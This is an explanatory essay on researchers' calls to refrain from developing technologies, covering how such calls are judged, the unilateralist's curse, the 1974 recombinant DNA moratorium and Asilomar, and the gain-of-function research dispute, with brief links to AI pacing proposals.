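# Researchers' calls not to build specific technologies: what held, what collapsed, and what follows for autonomous AI agents

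## What counts as a call to refrain, and how is its success judged?

Since the 1930s scientists have repeatedly asked colleagues, companies or governments to hold back a particular technology. Some of these requests held and some collapsed. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop work with recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists asked every nation to hold off making gene-edited babies. Since 2023 researchers have made similar requests about artificial intelligence (AI), including some about autonomous agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human approval of each step.

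A call to refrain is a public request by researchers that nobody build, publish or deploy a named capability, either temporarily or permanently. General warnings do not count. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried a single sentence, signed by leading AI scientists and the heads of major AI companies, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories neither promised to stop anything nor asked anyone else to, so there was no request to judge as a success or failure.

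Ordinary safety rules also don't count as calls to refrain, because they govern how people do work that is assumed to go ahead. The 1974 episode involved both restraint and safety rules. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the microbiologists' moratorium (a temporary halt to a defined activity) lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on safety guidelines for resuming the research. Proposals for AI treaties make a similar distinction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, separates controlled research, which is allowed under monitoring, from banned research.

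*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a borderline case. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed it, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing", the companies' word for deliberately slowing capability work so that safeguards can keep up. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so it is not strictly a call to refrain. But the signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, who would have to do much of the slowing.

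### Four points of restraint

Researchers can try to hold back a capability at four points: research, construction, publication and deployment. The 1974 moratorium applied to research, because the microbiologists gave up the experiments.

A call against construction leaves people free to study a subject as long as nobody builds the technology. One example is *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The call targets superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute hopes the text of the call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, will make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to build such systems.

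Restraint at publication comes after the work is done. In 2011, after two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, an advisory board to the US government recommended that the journals not publish the papers (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*).

The 2019 call on gene editing concerned deployment. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, opposed any clinical use of edited sperm, eggs or embryos to make children. It exempted laboratory research, provided that nobody transferred an edited embryo to a uterus, according to an extract on UNAM Global, a Mexican university news site.

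A single call can cover several points. *The Case for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement* asks governments to prohibit the development and the planetary-scale deployment of techniques for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and to cut off national funding for them.

Stopping research early keeps dangerous knowledge from existing, but it also gives up whatever good the research would have done, and nobody yet knows how much that is. This tradeoff is worst for technologies with many uses. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) rejects limits on foundational research in that field for this reason. It allows at most for limits on narrow applied strands, such as synthetic media, and expresses misgivings about scientific freedom even there. Stopping later makes restrictions easier to target, but more people already hold the knowledge. Lewis and colleagues also warn that a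 public dispute over whether to release it can point malicious readers to the dangerous part.

### Delay or renunciation, oneself or others

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas distinguishes delaying a technology from restraint proper, which means deciding to hold off indefinitely on developing it, or at least on deploying it. Most calls by scientists ask for delay, and they usually include an exit condition, a stated test or event that ends the moratorium.

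Some conditions for ending a moratorium are easier to apply than others. In 1974 the condition was a meeting, which somebody could organize. Lander and colleagues wanted a fixed period with no clinical use. After that, any nation could permit a specific application if it first gave public notice and consulted internationally, showed through a transparent evaluation that the application was justified, and established that its own society broadly agreed. The Los Angeles Times (2019) accordingly reported a temporary stop with no firm expiry. The superintelligence statement sets two conditions, that scientists broadly agree developers will keep the technology safe and under control, and that the public strongly supports building it. But it names no date and nobody to judge when these conditions have been met. If nobody has the authority to end a moratorium, it may become a ban by default.

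It also matters whom the request binds. The microbiologists of 1974 were giving up their own experiments, while most signatories of the superintelligence statement could not build superintelligence and were asking others to refrain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI capabilities across the industry, including at his own company. People who bind themselves can ensure at least their own compliance, and their sacrifice makes the request more believable. The standard objection is that someone else will do the work anyway. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* answers that abstaining sets an example which others imitate, but whether rivals do so may vary by field.

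### Four measures of success

Each case needs four measurements. Compliance is whether the people addressed did what the call asked. Duration is how long they complied. Scope is how much of the relevant work the restraint covered, since a promise by university scientists in one country leaves out companies, armies and everyone abroad. Counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened after the call and what would have happened without it.

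Compliance is the easiest measure of success to observe and also the easiest to misread. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) defines compliance as conformity between behavior and a rule, and effectiveness as the desired change in behavior that the rule causes. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect (evidence of Soviet cheating emerged later), but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. By contrast, most drivers break speed limits but still drive more slowly than they would without them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first few months.

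Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain that high compliance is common because states tend to sign treaties they can comfortably keep. They give the example of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three quarters. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces, Haydn in place of Mahler. An agreement should therefore be judged by its depth, meaning how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it.

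The deeper an agreement is, meaning the more it asks of its members, the more enforcement it needs. In one worked example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100% and each is tempted to cheat on a mutual cut. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% reduction. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cut gets larger. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the relationship matters for calls to refrain, which usually carry no penalty. It is unsurprising when scientists comply with a call that asks little of them. Compliance with a demanding, unenforced call would be much stronger evidence that calls can work.

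Measuring depth requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when the parties signed or the trend before it. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives the Kyoto Protocol as an example of a badly chosen baseline. The protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had made huge reductions before it did anything under the treaty. A call to refrain that coincides with a funding slump or a technical dead end can likewise get credit it did not earn.

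### Why the counterfactual is the hardest part

American states adopted many different speed limits in the 1990s, and Montana required only reasonable driving by day, so researchers had something close to a natural experiment. Such comparisons are seldom possible for technologies. There was only one recombinant DNA moratorium, for example, and no one can observe what would have happened without it. Analysts must rely on what Raustiala calls a thought experiment, their best guess at how events would have gone otherwise.

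The guess is difficult partly because the capability may have been unattractive or infeasible anyway. Maas lists many technologies that governments abandoned, among them nuclear-powered aircraft, which they gave up over worries about both risk and cost. The documents may not show how much the worry about risk mattered, and the officials involved may not have known themselves. One way to reduce this problem is to study only cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up over harms that would have fallen on others, as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* does. This excludes technologies that were easy to give up, but it requires estimating what an unbuilt technology would have been worth.

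The record is also lopsided. Maas argues that people remember new weapons and broken arms control agreements, while technologies that were proposed but never built end up as footnotes, if anyone wrote them down at all. Later readers assume that an abandoned project was never viable. This survivorship bias makes restraint look rarer than it was. Maas is right that this should temper pessimism, but a thin record cannot support much optimism either. Missing documents are as consistent with ideas that went nowhere as with ideas that people wisely dropped, and Maas accepts that in some cases the people in charge simply thought the technology would not work or would cost too much.

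The effect can also be negative. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that the weapons were useful and began developing its own, and that American alarm about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a program. Withholding information can also hinder defense. In 2013 the discoverers of what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin, resistant to existing antitoxins, kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, which limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories later obtained the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings on how well the antitoxins worked.

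### The unilateralist's curse

Scope matters more for some capabilities because a single defector is enough to make the call fail, however many others comply. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. If nineteen decide against it but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs, the planet is still cooled.

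The general problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several actors can each take some step, that all of them want only the common good, and that each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, most will see that it is, but the one who acts is the one with the most favorable estimate. The more actors there are, the further that estimate is likely to be above the true value. Someone can therefore take a harmful step even if nobody is selfish or reckless. Auctions have the same structure, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the goods.

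The arithmetic is short. Let *n* actors be capable of the step, and let each go ahead with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that each actor goes ahead | 3 actors | 10 actors | 30 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
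| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |

If thirty capable actors are each 90% likely to hold back, at least one will almost certainly go ahead. To bring that risk down to 10%, each actor's chance of going ahead would have to be no more than about 0.35%, or one in 285. Even careful actors may go ahead because they misjudge the harm. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if a step's harm equals the typical size of an actor's error, each actor has about a 16% chance of misjudging the step as beneficial. With four such actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is about one half.

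The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but real actors rarely do so fully. If all thirty rely on the same risk assessment, they will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, they all proceed or all hold back, and the chance that at least one proceeds is 10%, however many there are. A chokepoint (a funder, supplier, journal or scarce input through which most work on a capability must pass) has a similar effect, because one decision replaces many. Imitation does too, if those who abstain persuade others to abstain.

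Competition links decisions in a more dangerous way, because where actors fear each other, a rumor that one has started makes the rest more likely to start. A value of *p* estimated in calmer times will then be too low. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The physicist Joseph Rotblat saw in 1939 that uranium fission might produce an enormous explosion and at first vowed to tell nobody. Once war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, told colleagues, and so set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the value of a step does not depend on who takes it, which fits Rotblat's case poorly.

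Actors who understand their position can protect themselves to some extent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they pool their information, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or demand a wider margin before acting, one that grows with the number of others who could act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse afflicts agents who act on their own first estimate, rather than all agents. The curse is strongest for publication, where, as *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* puts it, "just one well-meaning scientist" can release a hazard irretrievably. When harm grows with use, a single defector may do only a small part of the damage.

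A more basic objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They concede that history may not favor conformity, but reply that people may remember successful dissent better than failed dissent, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its critique on that concession. Neither side's reading of history changes the arithmetic, which gives the probability that somebody acts but not whether the act is bad.

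The same calculation applies in reverse when any one party can block a decision, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If lifting a moratorium requires the consent of thirty parties, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting when lifting it would be right, the moratorium will stay in place in 96% of such cases. Broad scientific consensus is a looser test than unanimity, but the closer an exit condition comes to giving everyone a veto, the more likely a moratorium is to outlast the reasons for it.

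## Why did the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium hold, and why was it lifted?

The moratorium began with an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University gave up. In 1971 Berg, a biochemist, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join the virus's DNA to bacterial DNA and put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, which would copy the viral genes for her to study. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course that June, her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition", as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

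Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter. By then, a researcher in his laboratory had joined the two DNAs in a test tube. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what followed. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves matching "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, which made DNA easy to join. She built the SV40 hybrid and then destroyed it without putting it into bacteria. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the method on less alarming material, plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. In March 1973 they got *E. coli* to copy a plasmid they had assembled, and by October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had done the same with frog DNA.

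Berg's decision to hold back had applied only to his own group. By early 1974 scientists were writing to ask for plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumor virus experiment he had abandoned, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Participants at a 1973 conference had heard Boyer's results and written to the National Academy of Sciences, which then asked Berg to form a committee on the hazards. The committee met in April 1974 and decided to ask everyone else to stop too.

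### What the letter asked for

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared on July 26, 1974. Its eleven signers, who included Berg, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the codiscoverer of DNA's structure, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 experiments involved making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. Type 2 experiments involved linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

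The signatories asked scientists to weigh carefully any plan to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, since many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumor viruses. They did not ask anyone to stop this work. Morrow's frog experiment was work of this kind, so the moratorium did not cover the research with the most obvious commercial promise.

The letter also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee. The committee would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. The signatories also called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

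The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate methods of preventing the molecules from spreading, and the second condition turned out to matter more.

### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, calls it the classic example of a true moratorium. The letter provided for no inspections, so these judgments can rest only on the absence of known violations. "Universally" is also too strong, because the Soviet Union had already started FERMENT, a secret program to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA (Cobb, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, 2025), and outsiders could not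 have known what its scientists were deferring. Among openly publishing scientists, though, compliance seems to have been very high for the seven months between the letter and the end of the planned meeting.

The moratorium held partly because so few people could do the experiments. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale recalls "a very tiny number" of researchers, which made it possible to keep the work more or less under control. Several leaders of the field had signed the letter, including Boyer, whose laboratory was a major source of EcoRI. A newcomer who wanted to ignore the letter might well have had to ask a signatory for materials.

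Funding was another point of control. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and gave grants to some European laboratories. It had no rules on recombinant DNA in 1974, so nobody risked losing a grant for breaking one. But scientists who depended on the agency, and who knew that the letter called for NIH guidelines, had good reason not to defy their most prominent colleagues.

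The request was also easy to honor. It covered only two kinds of experiment, and a meeting to reconsider it was months away. Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far the parties depart from what they would otherwise have done. By that measure, the moratorium was fairly shallow for the field as a whole, but deeper for the scientists who had been asking for plasmids to use with tumor viruses. Their requests are the best evidence that the letter changed what scientists did, since at least some of them would probably have gone ahead that year without it.

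A longer halt might have broken down. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, found that some European biologists suspected the Americans of creating a "closed shop", in which those with the first results would keep exploring them while telling everyone else to wait. Berg addressed this suspicion by involving Europeans. He invited the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner to help organize the Asilomar meeting, and the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, cosponsored it. Almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States.

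### How Asilomar replaced the halt

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Some, including Watson, now wanted to drop the restrictions. He complained that nobody could measure the risks. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less sympathetic outsiders would regulate them. On the last day most participants agreed that the research should resume under safeguards.

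In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment as closely as possible. They proposed four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Level | Example of work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
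| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses in bacteria | Gloves, reduced air pressure in the laboratory, weakened host bacteria |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or ecosystems | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |
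| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; cultures above 10 liters that make harmful products | None yet adequate |

The weakened hosts were the main innovation. Walls and air filters can fail, and people make mistakes, but a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if it escapes. The participants expected such strains to improve safety by many orders of magnitude. They also agreed to share the strains freely, which gave laboratories an easy way to comply.

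Nobody had evaluated the hazards by then. Berg and colleagues wrote that doing so had proved extremely difficult, and that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. The scientists therefore ended the moratorium under the letter's second alternative condition, adequate methods of preventing spread. Those methods were still partly plans because the safer strains were under development, so experiments that required the new strains in effect had to wait until somebody built them.

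### Rules for some laboratories, and a dispute in Cambridge

In June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on these principles. They graded physical containment from P1, standard microbiological practice, to P4, which used the techniques for handling the most dangerous known pathogens. Biological containment ran from EK1, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, on average no more than one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 researchers had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, but the guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH grants.

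They also did not settle the matter for people who lived near the laboratories. Harvard was planning a P3 facility in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about the dispute in a local newspaper and held hearings, where he asked whether such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. That summer the council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in the city and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. Cook-Deegan's account suggests the council did not lift the moratorium until early 1977.

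According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the board accepted the research but asked for more precautions than NIH did, including health monitoring of laboratory workers. The council made the rules law and banned P4 work completely. David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had helped organize Asilomar, complained to his university that the city was forbidding experiments that NIH allowed. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. The National Library of Medicine states that no federal, state or local proposal of the 1970s became law. This is true of Congress, but Cambridge did pass a law.

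### Breaches in the race to clone insulin

Researchers soon had a stronger incentive to break the new rules than they had had to break the moratorium. Several groups were competing to clone the gene for insulin, which could bring them scientific credit and lead to a valuable drug. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid called pBR322. An NIH committee had approved the plasmid, but the agency's director had not yet certified it, which the guidelines required before anyone could use it.

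Accounts differ on how the group responded. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they destroyed the material as soon as they realized their error. Cook-Deegan writes that they learned of the violation on March 1 and destroyed the bacteria on March 19. Yi, citing a January 1978 report to NIH, dates the discovery to February 4 and says that the group kept working with the clones and showed that one contained insulin sequences. If Yi's date is right, the group may have made the initial mistake innocently, but it knowingly delayed destroying the material.

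Ullrich then repeated the cloning with a certified plasmid, and UCSF announced the success in May. Some scientists doubted that the group could have done the published experiment in the roughly three weeks after certification. According to Cook-Deegan, the certified plasmid was also the less safe of the two. The breach probably endangered nobody, but it showed how weak the sense of obligation had become in a competitive laboratory. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

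Boyer's company, Genentech, found a legal way around the rules. The guidelines dealt with unknown fragments of natural DNA that might carry a hidden virus. A gene that chemists had built from scratch contained no such fragments, so Genentech commissioned one and used it to produce human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Its competitors at Harvard and UCSF wanted to clone the natural human gene, which required a P4 laboratory. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists Genentech hired, later said that the controversy had influenced the decision to use a synthetic gene. Regulation had pushed the company toward a method that avoided the suspected hazard.

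### Why the rules relaxed

In March 1977 most people in Washington expected Congress to regulate the research. Members had introduced two bills, and fourteen more followed over the next few years, but none became law. Scientists, especially Cohen, lobbied against them. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, recounts that Berg told a senator the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous" and that Watson called the original moratorium "a silly emotional response".

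The scientific case for strict rules was weakening at the same time. By late 1977 researchers largely agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was a safe host. In January 1978 virologists from the United States and Europe met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself and usually less risky. Biologists had also discovered introns, stretches within the genes of higher organisms that bacteria cannot process, so an animal gene that got into *E. coli* by accident would be unlikely to produce a working protein. NIH loosened its guidelines in December 1978 and suggested that people who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them.

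EMBO planned the most direct test of the hazard in 1976. Researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, to other DNA and measured how readily the combined molecules infected mouse cells. None was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so. By February 1980, when EMBO's advisers could cite the finished results, NIH had already relaxed the rules. The advisers used the results to argue for a "radical simplification" that would single out the very few experiments with a plausible hazard. If the 1974 letter had required researchers to measure the hazard before the moratorium could end, it might have lasted more than five years instead of seven months.

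Competition also sped up the change. EMBO's secretary, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not do because they lacked the facilities their rules required. French authorities had approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA at P3 containment that the United States allowed only at the stricter P4. The organizers of the Ascot meeting were advocates of lighter rules or risk researchers at NIH, and they did not officially invite Britain's advisory group, which included laboratory employees and representatives of the public. The people with the most to gain from relaxation therefore had a large part in judging the evidence for it, although the polyoma results later supported the meeting's conclusion.

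### What the celebrated version leaves out

The celebrated account of the moratorium is mostly accurate. In it, scientists foresaw a danger, stopped voluntarily, and wrote rules that let a valuable technology develop safely. Historians who revisited the episode for its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 mainly object to how narrowly the organizers defined the danger.

At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. One of the conference's working groups had drafted a call for an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organizers left it out of the statement they put to a vote. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether the issue was practical or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg offered a compromise sentence, which said that some experiments should not be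 done with the containment then available.

The omission looks bad in hindsight because members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in their country's weapons program, according to Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. But a stronger statement would probably have achieved little. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect on March 26, 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). A government prepared to violate that treaty was unlikely to defer to a conference of biologists.

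Excluding ethics had clearer consequences. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but they did not invite him. Nobody attended from his left-wing group, Science for the People. Its members sent an open letter arguing that the public had to take part in such decisions, and Brenner later said that most participants read it and threw it away. The excluded questions came up again in Cambridge a year later, and in 1977, when protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum chanted that they would not be cloned.

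In their defense, the organizers of the 1975 meeting say that a broader one might have agreed on nothing. The anniversary gathering at Asilomar in February 2025 offers some support for this. It brought together about 300 people, including social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities, to discuss subjects from weapons to synthetic cells. They produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of participants. Cobb, who attended the 2025 gathering, thinks the 1975 meeting could succeed by a vote because it had a single limited aim. He also says that its participants accepted rules largely because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

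Scheffler's history suggests that they overestimated the harm outside regulation would do. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge despite its strict ordinance, partly because the debate there was settled, while neighboring cities might still forbid the work. Biogen also helped the city revise its rules. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. The rules were not the only reason for this growth, since Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Californian companies did well where officials were more lenient. But local democratic control clearly did not destroy the industry.

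The most awkward part of the record is that Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Niels Reimers, a licensing officer at Stanford, had approached Cohen in May after reading a newspaper article about the frog DNA experiment. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure in June, a month before he and Boyer signed the call for a moratorium. Morrow refused to sign away his claim to be a coinventor and wrote to Berg in January 1975. Berg worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, and few participants at Asilomar knew about the application.

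Filing a patent did not violate the letter, which concerned experiments. The deadline to apply was also approaching, because Cohen and Boyer had published their first results in 1973. Cohen said he would not profit personally, and later argued that Stanford could use its licenses to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that patents controlled the technology's use, and the race for insulin supports this finding. Cobb argues that if the application had become widely known before or during the meeting, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

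Cobb concludes that the time to debate a technology is before large financial interests form around it, as scientists have recently tried to do with mirror bacteria. Berg first decided to stop in 1971, before such interests had formed, but the Asilomar conference opened three months after Stanford applied to patent the recombinant DNA technique.

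## Why is gain-of-function research still in dispute after fifteen years?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, but experiments that make pathogens more dangerous have been in dispute since 2011. The dispute led flu researchers to pause some of their own work in 2012, and in July 2026 the US banned federal funding for such experiments. Virologists cannot directly test whether an altered virus spreads among people, because they would have to expose people to it. By contrast, biologists were able to measure the hazard they feared from recombinant DNA within a few years of the 1974 moratorium.

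### The bird flu papers and the 2012 pause

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study human respiratory disease because their respiratory systems are similar to those of humans. H5N1 does not spread easily between people, but it often kills those who catch it from birds. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimated death rate of about 60%. The studies suggested that the virus might evolve the ability to spread between people in nature, and they left two laboratories holding versions that might already have that ability.

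NIH had funded both studies. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Three months later the board reversed itself. The revised papers suggested that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had implied, and nobody had found a workable way to share the details only with scientists who needed them. The board supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

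In January 2012, while the board's request still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible, so that governments and scientists could discuss the work. The pause lasted about a year. In February 2013, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it had ended the month before and that the US government had just issued new rules for research on H5N1 and other pathogens.

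Compliance seems to have been complete, for much the same reason as in 1974: few laboratories did the work, and their leaders had signed. But the researchers gave up little. They had already finished the two studies, and they paused only the follow-up experiments, which they could resume when they chose. They resumed once several governments had decided how to oversee the work, although nobody had yet shown that its benefits exceeded its risks.

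### The 2014 appeal and the funding pause

The next call came mainly from scientists who did not do these experiments. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That July, the Cambridge Working Group, a group of researchers who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt to most experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. They wanted the halt to last until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, including a comparison with safer methods, and they suggested a process modeled on Asilomar. Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, was one of the group's leaders, and hundreds of scientists eventually signed the call. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely, that the work was essential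 to public health, and that laboratories were already extensively regulated.

The working group could not stop the research, but the White House could withhold federal funding. In October 2014 it paused that funding for selected experiments with influenza and with the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects it thought the pause covered. NIH later exempted about half of the affected projects, so roughly ten remained paused.

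During the pause, the government commissioned a study of risks and benefits, as the working group wanted. The study did not produce agreement on either, so when the pause ended in December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments one at a time before funding them.

### Four reviews in seven years

Under the 2017 framework, an HHS panel had to review any project that officials "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page kept by the HHS agency for emergency preparedness, lists only four cases. Two were studies of how bird flu viruses spread between mammals. Scientific reviewers approved both in 2013, but the 2014 pause stopped the risky parts. NIH referred the two projects to the panel in 2018, and the panel accepted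 them with changes. NIH released the money in 2019, so the risky parts were on hold for more than four years, although the pause itself lasted three. The panel rejected the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two projects, which it received in 2019 and 2024. One went ahead without those parts, and the other received no funding.

Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, complains that the panel let almost all of its few cases proceed unmodified, but ASPR's record shows that it changed or refused something in every case. Britschgi's stronger complaint is that the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether the panel would see it.

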